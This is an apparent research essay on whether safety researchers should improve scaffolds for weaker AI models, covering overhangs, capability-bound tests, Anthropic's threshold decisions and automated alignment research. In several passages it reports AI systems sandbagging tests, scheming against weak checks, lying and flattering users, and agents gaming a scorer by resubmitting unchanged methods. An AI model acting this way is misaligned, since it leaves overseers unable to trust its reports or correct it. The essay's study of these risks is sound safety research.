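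Christiano's post supports elicitation work less than the work's supporters sometimes claim. He was ambivalent about the net effect of better agents, and he strongly discouraged anyone from improving agents as a way to make AI safer, because capabilities researchers would look for the same improvements themselves. He wanted METR to publish what it learned even if that sped up progress on agents a little. His view gives the outside researcher a reason to publish her findings on deception, but not to spend six months improving the scaffold.

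### Whether agents stayed readable

Critics in the comments disputed the idea that agents are unusually safe. They expected developers to stop dividing tasks into readable steps and instead train agents end to end, rewarding the whole system for success in complicated environments. Such an agent could plan inside the model, where nobody can read the plan. One critic said he knew of hardly any task where splitting the work among several model calls beat a good prompt. Another commenter offered Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, as a counterexample.

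Christiano replied that he would bet on widening gaps between a model's immediate answers, its answers after reasoning in text, and its answers with tools. That prediction has held up well. He also guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents work, which was wrong, because reinforcement learning on whole tasks became a major source of progress. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the model's original training.

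This weakens the safety argument for scaffolds but doesn't refute it. Today's models still do much of their hardest reasoning in text that people can read, although it may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer. Some scaffolds also fit Christiano's description closely, such as the code-based ones in Qian and colleagues' experiment, whose code anyone can inspect. But *AutoScaffold* showed that a technique that starts as a readable scaffold can end up in a model's weights, and whoever publishes the technique can't control whether this happens.

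Other commenters worried that publishing results might lead companies to compete for the top score on a test of dangerous abilities. ARC Evals had tried to avoid this by reporting how many agents completed each task, which makes models harder to compare.

### Whether a small head start grows

Conjecture published its post a few months before Christiano's, in reply to similar arguments that he and others had already made. Conjecture argues that small early improvements have large effects later because progress compounds. A graph in the post shows two exponential curves, and the one raised slightly near the start reaches a dangerous level of AI much sooner.

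Commenters pointed out that the "small" rise on the graph equalled a third to a half of all the time remaining. They also showed that compounding does not make a head start longer. If capability C grows in proportion to itself, so that dC/dt = kC, then multiplying C by m today brings every later milestone forward by

ln(m)/k.

If capability doubles every year, a 2% improvement brings a milestone forward by about 10 days, whether that milestone is one year away or ten. Even if growth isn't exponential, the improvement brings every later milestone forward by the same number of days, as long as the pace of growth depends only on the level of capability already reached.

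Conjecture answered with the example of a discovery that brings in $2 billion of extra investment. If that investment grows by 20% a year, it will be worth far more than $2 billion after ten years. It would be worth about $12.4 billion, but any other investment growing at the same rate would also be 6.2 times larger, so the discovery's share of the total would not have changed.

A lead can grow or shrink if the pace of progress also depends on something else. Chip factories take years to build however good the scaffolds are, so a lead in software shrinks if progress later has to wait for chips. Christiano's half-day figure relies on this mechanism. A lead can also grow, because an impressive result might attract investment that would never have come otherwise. Conjecture argues that this happened with chain of thought, which made models more useful and attracted attention and money. This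 argument is better than the one about compounding, though nobody has measured the effect.

Conjecture also worries that if every safety researcher excuses her own contribution to capabilities as negligible, the contributions could add up. Twenty projects that each bring a different technique forward by 4 days might add up to almost three months, though twenty versions of the same scaffold would have little more effect than one. One reply estimates the harm at roughly 1% of the value of safety work, but it concerns side effects of safety research, not deliberate attempts to improve capabilities.

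The post's remaining objection is that nobody has a theory that predicts which abilities are safe in which model, so a trick that is harmless with one model may be dangerous with the next. Conjecture therefore wants overwhelming evidence before anyone deliberately advances capabilities for the sake of safety, particularly since money and prestige already push researchers toward capabilities work. One commenter disagreed about the incentives, saying that many alignment researchers feel social pressure to avoid such work. It still seems right to ask for more evidence from someone who wants to improve a general-purpose scaffold than from someone who wants to measure one.

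### How much is left to elicit

The overhang argument depends on there being an overhang, and in 2025 people on LessWrong disagreed about whether there was a large one. Those who thought so argued that companies move on to the next model before they understand the current one, and that few researchers go back to models like GPT-3 or Llama 2. Users knew far more about getting results from language models than they had three years earlier, and would presumably know more in another three. If so, safety rules that apply only once a model shows a dangerous ability may take effect too late, because the model had the ability before anyone found it.

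Sceptics replied that the overhang had probably stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had brought out much of the ability that was easy to reach. They noted that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, with little more than a command line, and 74% with a better setup. One sceptic estimated that using vastly more computation on each task might produce the abilities of models 6 to 12 months newer, but at an impractical price. Another pointed out that METR had gained less from its work on prompts and tools than it could have by waiting six months for the companies to train their models further.

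The two sides were closer on messy tasks that a program can't mark. After letting Claude run a small shop, Anthropic thought that better instructions and business tools could fix many of its mistakes. Some participants expected similar gains for agents that use a web browser, since companies had put much less effort into them than into coding. A sceptic suggested assuming that perfect elicitation would raise a model's performance on messy tasks to the level it reaches on the tasks its developer trained it for, and treating that difference as the most elicitation could add. This is useful as a rough ceiling, but matching the difficulty of two such different kinds of task is largely guesswork.

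Evidence from 2026 mostly fits this division. METR found little left to gain on software tasks, while the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made poor research decisions. A better scaffold might have improved those decisions, but the models may have lacked the judgement altogether, in which case there was no unused ability to draw out.

One participant proposed testing whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's models if people used them as well as possible. Running each year's best scaffold on the previous year's models would show how much ability people had missed. Comparing the results across years would also show whether this overhang is growing. But the test would only find ability that today's methods can bring out, so it would still underestimate how much people had missed.

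### When using up a gain slows later progress

Suppose a scaffold makes existing models perform like models three months newer, and that another team would have found it after six months. Publishing it today immediately puts the world 90 days ahead. Six months later the other team would have produced the same jump, so most of the lead disappears. About 4 days of it remain, because research went 2.3% faster in the meantime. In this example about 95% of the acceleration is later undone, slightly more than the top of Christiano's range.

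That result depends on three conditions. First, someone else would have to close the overhang reasonably soon anyway. If nobody else would have found the scaffold for ten years, almost none of the lead disappears in that time. Second, the early demonstration must not bring in new money or lead to further discoveries, or some of the lead will persist. Third, the world has to be safe at the higher level of capability in the meantime. If today's models lack only the scaffold to become dangerous, releasing it early is plainly bad, as a commenter on Conjecture's post observed.

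The refund is also largest for neglected work. Christiano notes that the average refund across all kinds of progress must be zero, because speeding up everything by one day makes everything happen one day earlier. An area gives time back only if spending on it is unusually low now and will rise later. This was much more true of agents in 2023 than it is now. Companies now put a great deal of money and compute into coding assistants, so there is little reason to expect a large refund from improving a coding scaffold. Messy research tasks may still be neglected, though companies have strong reason to want them solved.

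History offers little support for sudden catch-up growth. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside interruption, such as a war or a ban, was followed by rapid growth back to the old trend because the technology's inputs had kept improving. The closest match was the land speed record, which stood still from 1939 to 1947 and made no significant progress until 1963. Cars with jet engines, which had been developed for aircraft, then raised the record rapidly for two years, but this growth didn't quite reach the old trend and didn't last. A discussion of the findings added the US navy between the world wars as a possible partial case, with different causes.

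AI Impacts was studying what might happen after a ban on AI development. Bans tend to leave restrictions behind and drive away investors and skilled staff, which helps explain why growth doesn't bounce back. None of this applies to elicitation, where an ability sits unused in a model while the industry keeps growing. The land speed record fits Christiano's argument better than the overall finding suggests. So few people cared about fast cars that nobody fitted a jet engine earlier, and he thinks this kind of neglect creates an overhang.

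A researcher at AI Impacts also described unpublished work in which large advances in AI and other technologies seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. That counts against Christiano's argument that an advance now slows progress later, although the data were limited and the researcher had done no rigorous statistics.

Getting more out of weaker models could make progress smoother even if it doesn't slow later progress enough to offset the earlier gain. It may be safer for people to discover a model's hidden abilities gradually than for a company to release them all at once in a much stronger model. This argument is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after their release. If a model that anyone can download could help someone make a weapon, it is better for careful testers to find out before its developer releases a more capable successor.

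## What safety gains from better-used weaker models

Discovering that an existing model is more capable than anyone thought improves safety only if someone acts differently as a result. Safety researchers also hope that better use of weaker models will provide extra research labour and useful assistants that are unlikely to scheme. Any of these benefits could be zero, so each needs its own estimate.

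### When a test score is an upper limit

A developer that tests for a dangerous ability usually wants an upper limit, a score the model won't exceed in real use. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides setting this limit into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors (hidden security holes) a model could insert into the developer's code in a month. The developer then builds test tasks that resemble the harmful work, gets the model to do them as well as it can, and extrapolates from the results to the real setting. Poor elicitation at the third step makes the limit too low, so the model looks safer than it is.

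The limit can fail if someone uses the model better than the testers did. Redwood Research considers this fairly easy to assess, since it means comparing the testers' labour and skill with those of potential users. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch all the lone terrorists who might try the same thing. But no test team can match the whole research community over several years, so the developer has to repeat the tests as scaffolds and fine-tuning improve. Repeating them helps less with an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw it.

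Developers don't always show that their testers try hard enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point because the developer promised intensive elicitation but didn't show that its efforts would match an attacker's.

The model may also do better in real use than in the test, either because it was sandbagging or because it had learned to imitate human methods that don't suit it. Testers can try to fix this by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task, but that works only under three conditions:

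1. A model that holds back on the test tasks must also hold back on the training tasks. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training. If the model underperforms only on a task in the other five, the training never touches the problem.
2. The training must penalise the weak performance. Human graders may not recognise that a model could have done better, and human examples may teach it a worse method. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so copying the experts might have made them worse.
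3. The training must remove the behaviour that it penalises. A handful of expensive human examples may be too few. In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid ever trying the strategies that would reveal its ability.

Experiments with password-protected abilities can check whether such fine-tuning works, but only for abilities that researchers already know about.

### One model on both sides of a mark

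In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, a threshold that would trigger extra safeguards. In one test, the model had to speed up a kernel, a low-level program that does heavy computation. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 8 hours to achieve a 200-fold speedup and about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold one. The model's best speedup was 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. By Anthropic's estimates, the model appeared to do just under a day's expert work with the standard scaffold and more than a week's with the experimental one.

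A rule based on the 300-fold mark would have given opposite answers for the two scaffolds. Anthropic had no such rule and relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because its automated tests had become too easy to rule anything out. Five at first said that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could after three months of better scaffolding, but none held that view after follow-up questions. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but called the case for this conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage, which it had already promised for any model more capable than Opus 4.5. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Opus 5 was still not close to replacing its researchers, so one very high score had not meant that replacement was imminent.

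In another test, Opus 4.6 came even closer to the threshold, which was 22.5 out of 45 hard software problems. It solved an average of 21.24. A scaffold that helped it solve one or two more would have put it over the threshold, but that would have changed nothing, because Anthropic had already adopted the security measures that crossing it required.

The value of better elicitation in a risk test is the chance that it changes a decision, multiplied by the value of that change. Suppose it adds five points to a typical score, one model in ten scores less than five points below a threshold, and developers act on half of the results that newly cross it. Better elicitation then changes the decision in one test in twenty. It has no benefit if every score is far from the threshold, if the safeguards are already in place, or if testers already get as much out of the model as better elicitation would.

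A higher score from better elicitation isn't always a better estimate of risk, because elicitation corrects only for tests that understate the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it unclear whether chemical and biological tests understate or overstate the danger, partly because they examine single tools, while a real attempt might combine several AI systems.

A tester may be able to show that a standard setup understated a model's ability without publishing the better method. Anthropic's discussion of the 427-fold speedup does this, calling the scaffold experimental without explaining how it works. But a number alone is not enough. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, points out that a claim about a model's abilities covers only one test setup unless it explains how the testers used the model. A tester can state the computing budget, the tools and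 the general type of scaffold, and let the developer or a government institute inspect the code in private. That would also provide much of the public knowledge that Christiano wants. Releasing the scaffold would help other testers, but attackers could use it too.

### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models could help alignment researchers as much as they help the people who build new models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later tested this on problems that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

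The ten were sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, power seeking, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), social bias, privacy violation, jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing).

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, four of them surveyed the research literature, and then five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. Once a monitor approved the code, the researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The researchers could build on one another's results, but they could not train the model on test questions or on answers from a stronger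 model.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed:

(score − original) / (1 − original).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of its gap to 1.0. The score for each failure was the geometric mean of three to five benchmarks, so a method that didn't help on one of them scored zero overall. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

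For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans never saw results and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents scored roughly 150 methods per failure. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly luck, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average or the best human proposal. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20%, but the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

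The findings hold only for failures that someone can already measure, though the first version of the study had the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. When agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and they checked for lost abilities only in maths, general knowledge and following instructions. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

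### What this implies for weaker models

The main experiments used Opus 4.8, a strong model, and didn't test a much weaker one in its place. They don't show that a cheap open-weight model could do the same work, even with a very good scaffold.

In a separate trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, while the released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%. This shows that a model can help to align a stronger one, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker on the Epoch Capabilities Index (156 against 158). It could design training data but not new training methods. Sonnet 5 also optimised for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, which probably inflates its result.

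The experiment provides a little direct evidence about elicitation. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the scaffold in their work on sycophancy while keeping the model the same. The share of the gap closed fell from 23% to 17% without the forum where agents shared their results, and from 29% to 21% without the literature survey. Each version ran only once, so chance could explain either difference.

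The costs are less encouraging for anyone who wants to save money by improving a weaker model. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, so five cost about $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips for training. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour proposal. At these prices, a small non-profit might do better to rent the stronger model than to spend six months building a scaffold for a cheap one.

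The outside researcher can check this because Chen and colleagues released their code. She could run her open-weight model in place of Opus 4.8, first in their scaffold and then in her own, and compare how much of the gap each setup closes per dollar on a benchmark the agents haven't seen.

She also needs to know how much of her work can be scored quickly and automatically. If that is 20% of her work and the scaffold makes it five times faster, her total output rises by about 19%, according to the same bottleneck formula that applies to AI R&D. She gains nothing if she can already use a stronger model that does the work equally well for the same price, or if checking the results takes as long as producing them.

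### The strongest models that people can trust

Renting a stronger model doesn't help if nobody can trust it with the work. In a 2025 post, *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that people may one day have far more capable models without being confident that those models aren't scheming. The best models they can trust might then be only about as capable as those of 2025. Greenblatt expects trusted models to be considerably better than that, but he finds the pessimistic case plausible, especially if AI advances quickly.

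Some safety experiments need a trusted model. For example, researchers might test a method for detecting hidden aims by training such aims into one copy of a model and checking whether the method can tell that copy apart from an untouched one. If the untouched copy was already misaligned, the comparison is not a valid test of the method.

Greenblatt also expects much future safety research to use weak models because they need less computation. Suppose an experiment runs a large model a million times, and an AI researcher uses the equivalent of another thousand runs to design it. With ten times as much computation for the design, the researcher might find an equally informative experiment on a model that takes a hundredth of the computation to run. The total would fall from the equivalent of 1,001,000 runs of the large model to 20,000, about a fiftyfold reduction. Greenblatt acknowledges that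 the tradeoff would rarely be this simple. Unlike the argument about trust, this one gives little reason to work on getting better research out of weak models, because the weak model is the one being studied and a stronger model may do the research.

The value of building a scaffold today depends on the chance that people will trust only models well below the frontier, and on the chance that the scaffold would still be useful by then. If these are 25% and 20%, the project has a 5% chance of mattering. The second figure may be too high, because strong models can write scaffolds for weaker ones, as Qian and colleagues showed. But people who don't trust the strong model would have to inspect everything it wrote, and a scaffold already built and tested by people could save them that work.

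The benefit disappears if the strongest models turn out to be trustworthy, or if the scaffold makes the weaker model less trustworthy. According to Redwood Research, if a model can't work out how to sandbag, that is one piece of evidence that it isn't sandbagging. Testers would have to repeat that check with the scaffold in place.

### Who works with weaker models

Much safety research already uses models below the frontier, as Greenblatt notes, and most of Chen and colleagues' experiments did too. Academics often have less choice of model. *Frontier Lag* describes a "publication elicitation gap", in which researchers publish results from models without drawing out the models' full ability, and suggests that slow publication, limited access and poor reporting may affect this gap.

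Independent testers have similar problems. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned that these testers already had too little access to models and that tighter security would make this worse. It offered grants, typically of $200,000 to $5 million, for better tests and related research, including work on how much scaffolds and fine-tuning improve a model.

Outside researchers who have only cheap or open models gain the most from better elicitation of those models. To benefit, they need the scaffold itself or at least a usable description of it, whereas a risk test may require only a score. Safety teams at AI companies gain less because their colleagues can already use stronger models. Their main reasons to get more out of weaker models are that these models are easier to trust, that they can do bulk work too expensive for the best model, and that better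 elicitation makes tests more accurate for older models that customers still use.

### Whether more research means less risk

More safety research can also make people wrongly confident. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. Later experiments expose mistakes in most fields, but people may discover a mistake in alignment research only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

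Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI mistakes may be harder to catch than human ones. Training rewards agents for work that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents with the same weights and training are also likely to have the same blind spots.

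Shared blind spots limit how much additional research can help. Suppose that each of five tests has a 30% chance of missing a scheming model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.2%. But if there is a 10% chance that they all share a flaw that hides the scheming, they will all miss it at least 10% of the time, and fifty more tests with the same flaw wouldn't reduce that. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy used the same published technique. A weaker model from another developer might make different mistakes, but a thousand copies of one cheap model would mostly repeat the same ones.

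Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by choosing failures for which they could test a method on a benchmark instead of relying on a person's opinion of whether it works. Someone still has to judge whether the benchmark measures the kind of deception that matters. More labour is most likely to reduce risk where researchers agree on how to measure a failure and a developer is ready to use the fix.

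A safety group can roughly judge whether doing more research would improve safety by counting how many of its last ten projects changed how someone trained, tested or released a model. The count will miss research that becomes useful years later. But if the count is zero, a scaffold that doubles the group's output may produce twice as many papers without changing what developers do.

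## Whether the gains can be confined to safety work

Even if a safety group makes good use of every extra result, it has a problem if the same scaffold speeds up the people training the next frontier model. Differential acceleration tries to avoid this by advancing abilities useful for safety faster than dangerous ones. In 2026, safety researchers disagreed about whether it can work. Much depends on whether safety research needs skills that AI R&D can mostly do without.

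### Skills that companies neglect

In a February 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Stastny argue for making AI systems able to automate safety research before those systems reach more dangerous milestones. This would permit an earlier handoff, in which people let AI systems do safety research and make strategic decisions largely without checking their work. Such systems might work more than 30 times as fast as people. If they lacked one essential skill, the developer would have to wait for a stronger model, which would be harder to trust.

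The skills most likely to be missing are those that are hard to score, such as weighing arguments that no experiment can settle, anticipating safety problems, and making strategic decisions with little feedback. Customers soon complain if a company's coding assistant writes broken programs, but the company may take years to learn that a model gave bad advice about AI policy. Greenblatt and Stastny expect companies to get models to follow instructions well on short tasks that are easy to check, and to put less effort into the rest. They concede that commercial work on harder tasks might produce methods that also help safety, but have no firm view on how likely that is.

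They suggest training models on problems that require judgement but can still be scored, such as forecasting or games with uncertain rules. Developers could also collect examples from human experts and run experiments to see which kinds of practice improve judgement on other tasks. If a safety project depended on mathematical proofs, it might make sense to train a model to be extremely good at proofs and little else.

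They are much less keen on general elicitation, which they expect to speed up AI progress if it works. They think it is rarely the best use of effort, except perhaps late in a period of very rapid progress, when nothing else would remove an obstacle to safety work. The outside researcher's scaffold mostly does general elicitation, so she can cite their essay in support of her project only if the scaffold also improves some skill that companies neglect.

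### How better judgement could lower the risk

The argument for improving judgement can be framed as a planning problem. Suppose a fairly careful company is three months ahead of a reckless rival. In that time it has to work out how to align stronger models, design safeguards and negotiate with governments, which would take its human staff 25 years. It therefore needs to work 100 times faster than people can. Many copies of a fast AI system might manage that, but not if people have to understand and approve each step. If good checking tools let people work ten times faster than they could alone, they would finish only a tenth of the work in time.

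The company therefore faces two risks. The rival may cause a catastrophe before the work is done, or the company's own AI may be scheming and take advantage of the lack of checks. The company can decide how long to keep training more capable models, how to divide the remaining time between testing the final model and using it, and how closely people check its work. Longer training makes the model better at the work, but also better at fooling tests and perhaps more likely to scheme, and it leaves less time to test and use the model.

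Suppose a safety project improves the model's judgement at every level of general ability. If the company changes nothing else, its AI does more of the work and makes fewer bad decisions. The company could instead stop training earlier, when the model has the judgement the company needs but is less able to deceive anyone.

Some of the improvement will probably make the model better at scheming too, since a good strategist can also plan a deception. A simple calculation shows why this need not defeat the argument. Suppose judgement and the ability to scheme both rise by one point for each point of general ability, and that a handoff requires 100 points of judgement. The safety project adds b points of judgement, and a fraction t of that gain also goes into scheming. The company can then stop training b points earlier, which lowers the ability to scheme by

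(1 − t) × b.

With b = 10 and t = 0.3, the company stops at 90 and faces a scheming ability of 93 instead of 100. If training adds ten points a month, the company also saves a month. That month could matter a lot, because Greenblatt and Stastny guess that, after a good handoff, AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead.

### When the same improvement adds risk

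The conclusion reverses if the company doesn't stop earlier. Suppose it trains until a fixed date and reaches 100 points of general ability whatever anyone else does. The safety project then raises judgement to 110 and the ability to scheme to 103. The AI will do better work if it is trustworthy but be more dangerous if it isn't.

The project also looks worse if the company never hands its safety work over to AI. People would still check everything, so their speed would limit how much got done, and better AI judgement would help only a little. The AI's extra ability to scheme would remain. Never handing over the work is a realistic possibility because, as Greenblatt and Stastny point out, deferring to AI sounds more frightening than training a stronger model, so a company may keep training while it puts off the handoff.

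Rivals may benefit too. If the safety project publishes a benchmark for judgement, a rival can use it to train a model that chooses better experiments. In the example, the careful company saves about 30 days, but if the benchmark brings the rival 21 days closer, only about nine of those days are left.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) describes the best-known benchmark of this kind, a set of 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Experts rated the arguments, and a model scores well if its ratings agree with theirs. According to Epoch AI, the dataset is not public, and anyone who wants it has to ask Redwood Research. This makes it harder for a careless rival to train on the data. But two of the six people who introduced the index work at Anthropic, so the restriction doesn't keep the work away from frontier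 companies altogether.

Several other assumptions could be wrong. Larger models might scheme less, for example because they learn from fewer examples and developers can grade each one more carefully, which would make stopping early less valuable. Better strategic judgement might also help a company's leaders or a government to seize power, and closer oversight of the AI wouldn't prevent that if the same people controlled the oversight. The workload of 25 years is also a guess. If the true figure were two and a half years, people with good checking tools might finish in time without any handoff.

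### Whether safety research and AI R&D need different skills

Critics of differential acceleration doubt that safety research and AI R&D need separate skills. Models reason badly about messy questions and become unreliable when nobody can grade their answers, which holds back both kinds of work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made poor research decisions in ordinary machine learning projects, which supports this view. A technique that fixed those decisions would be valuable to any frontier company.

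The best reply is that the same improvement helps safety work more than other AI research. A company can often make up for poor judgement by trying a hundred ideas and keeping whichever gets the best score. A safety researcher can't do that if no score measures whether a model is trustworthy. This argument is convincing for work such as making code faster, where each attempt costs little. It is less convincing for large training experiments, because a company that can afford only a few of them gains a lot from choosing well.

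Benchmark results seem to support the critics. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, so a single dimension of general capability accounts for most of the pattern in their scores. In a separate analysis of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean every benchmark put the models in the same order.

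Newer models are usually better at everything because their developers used more compute and better data, so the fact that skills improve together doesn't show that improving one improves the others. To find out whether a particular improvement spreads, researchers have to make it and then test the model on other tasks.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index measures the neglected skills more directly. It combines the argument ratings (60% of the score) with two other tests (20% each). One checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, such as whether it ever rates "A and B" as more likely than "A" alone. The other consists of questions about decisions in which a model must predict its own behaviour or that of its copies. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91 rather than 100, because the experts' ratings contain some noise. The best model in August 2026,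 Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

Models still have room to improve at conceptual reasoning, but they are already improving. Scores for each company's most generally capable model have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the limit of the argument test in about a year. A project to improve this skill may therefore bring gains forward by months rather than years. However, some models are evidently better at conceptual reasoning than their general ability would suggest. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash beat their companies' other models on many outside benchmarks, but not on this index. Differential acceleration would have to produce this kind of difference on purpose.

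### How a narrow gain can spread

An improvement aimed at one skill may also improve others. Critics point to step-by-step prompting, which helps with far more than school maths problems. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Critics also note that training on logic puzzles has improved models' scores on unrelated maths tests.

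Supporters can reply that the gains from scaffolds may spread to other work less than the gains from training do. The rules that strong models wrote for GPT-5.4-mini, about which character had seen which event, would not help someone repair a failed training run. Ability can also be narrow, as with chess programs, which play far better than any human but can't do anything else.

The method for building a scaffold can spread even when the scaffold itself doesn't. Anyone with sample questions from AI R&D could have a strong model write a scaffold for those questions, as Qian and colleagues did with their own. A researcher who wants to keep a gain inside safety work therefore has to consider both what her technique does now and how easily someone could rebuild it for another purpose.

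Greenblatt and Stastny think it very likely that, once AI is capable enough for a handoff, training on one kind of task will noticeably improve performance on others. They welcome this, since practice at forecasting might then improve judgement about alignment. But if forecasting practice helps with something as different as alignment, it will probably also help with choosing training experiments. As with the earlier test of consistency, supporters need to explain why the gain would spread to alignment but not to choosing training experiments.

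### Lost time for everyone else

Faster AI progress also leaves less time for work that AI doesn't speed up much, such as negotiating a treaty, raising money for a new research group, or building technology that can verify what a data centre is doing. Suppose a project brings dangerous AI four days closer, as in the earlier example, and 500 people do this kind of work. Together they lose 2,000 days, or about five and a half years of one person's time. Whatever the project adds to safety research has to make up for that lost time.

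The natural reply is to also improve AI that helps these people. Forethought, for example, wants AI that forecasts events, analyses policies and helps negotiators find agreements that benefit both sides. Critics answer that AI companies have the best models and the most compute, so a company that opposed a pause could lobby against it with better tools than its opponents.

That answer is strong for lobbying, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It is much weaker for work such as verifying a treaty or finding a deal that both sides prefer, which can benefit everyone even when all sides have the same tools. Still, better tools only partly make up for lost time, because governments will take months to agree to a treaty that an assistant may draft in an afternoon.

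### Skill or trust

Critics also object that a handoff depends more on trust than on skill. Today's models flatter users, sometimes lie, and don't always follow their developers' rules. A model that could do brilliant alignment research would be no use for a handoff if nobody could tell whether it was doing its best. These critics expect models to gain the missing skills anyway as they improve, and would rather work directly on alignment, for instance by stopping models from behaving differently when they notice a test.

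Greenblatt and Stastny assume for most of their essay that someone has already dealt with scheming. They think that on the path they expect by default, somewhat more of the risk comes from AI systems that lack judgement or don't really try than from systems that scheme. But for a developer that takes great care and has months to spare, they think most of the remaining risk comes from scheming.

This makes the objection strongest for a careful company with time to spare, which is also where the argument for better judgement seemed strongest, because it needs such a company. The two can still be reconciled, because the company would use its better judgement to stop training earlier, which lowers the risk of scheming. But that benefit depends on a decision the company hasn't yet made, whereas a better method for detecting scheming would help whenever the company stopped training.

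Bowkis and colleagues warn that a handoff could also fail without any scheming. Nobody can directly measure whether a very advanced AI is aligned, so agents assessing their successors would have to measure something simpler and argue that it is a good guide to alignment. Agents with better judgement should make fewer mistakes in that argument, but people would find it hard to confirm that they had.

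Alignment work, which critics propose as an alternative, also has effects outside safety that they sometimes understate. Greenblatt and Stastny note that poor alignment currently limits how useful AI is, so better alignment may also make AI more useful for everything else. RLHF, the training method behind ChatGPT, is the standard example. Critics accept this, and they prefer alignment research that addresses the central problem to research that mainly makes a product more pleasant to use.

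### Which research AI speeds up first

Even a tool that improves every skill equally may help capabilities research more than safety research, and capabilities research will probably benefit first. It usually has a measurable target, such as the speed of a program or a score on a benchmark. More of it is routine engineering, it has more public papers and code for models to learn from, and companies have more to gain from automating it. A scheming model would also have more reason to sabotage safety research than to sabotage work that made its successors more capable.

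By these standards, building scaffolds is one of the easiest parts of AI research to automate, since each attempt takes few resources to run and is easy to score. This makes it less likely that a general scaffold will stay useful mainly for safety.

How much AI helps varies within both capabilities research and safety research. Finding better ways to do a model's main training run takes so much compute that extra labour may help relatively little. In safety, much of the work on testing for dangerous abilities is engineering, as is much of the work on control, which means preventing harm from a model even if it is misaligned. AI should help with this work much sooner than with alignment theory, where progress comes mostly from new ideas and is hard to recognise.

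The results of capabilities research may also become harder to measure. Developers can find an AI's weaknesses in an afternoon when it can do most jobs that take an hour, but once it can do most jobs that take a week, a straightforward test takes a week. Many safety experiments, such as checking how a model responds to a temptation to cheat, would still take minutes. But slower testing wouldn't slow down work on running the same model more cheaply, which doesn't require measuring new abilities.

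Safety researchers can influence the order in which safety research and other AI research benefit. They can turn more of their problems into tasks that can be scored reliably, as Chen and colleagues did with ten kinds of misbehaviour. A company could let its safety staff use a new model for a month before anyone uses it to train the next one, or set aside a fixed share of its compute for automated safety research. For a safety team inside an AI company, these measures would probably confine the gains better than trying to keep a scaffold secret from colleagues.

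### Rules that treat AI R&D differently

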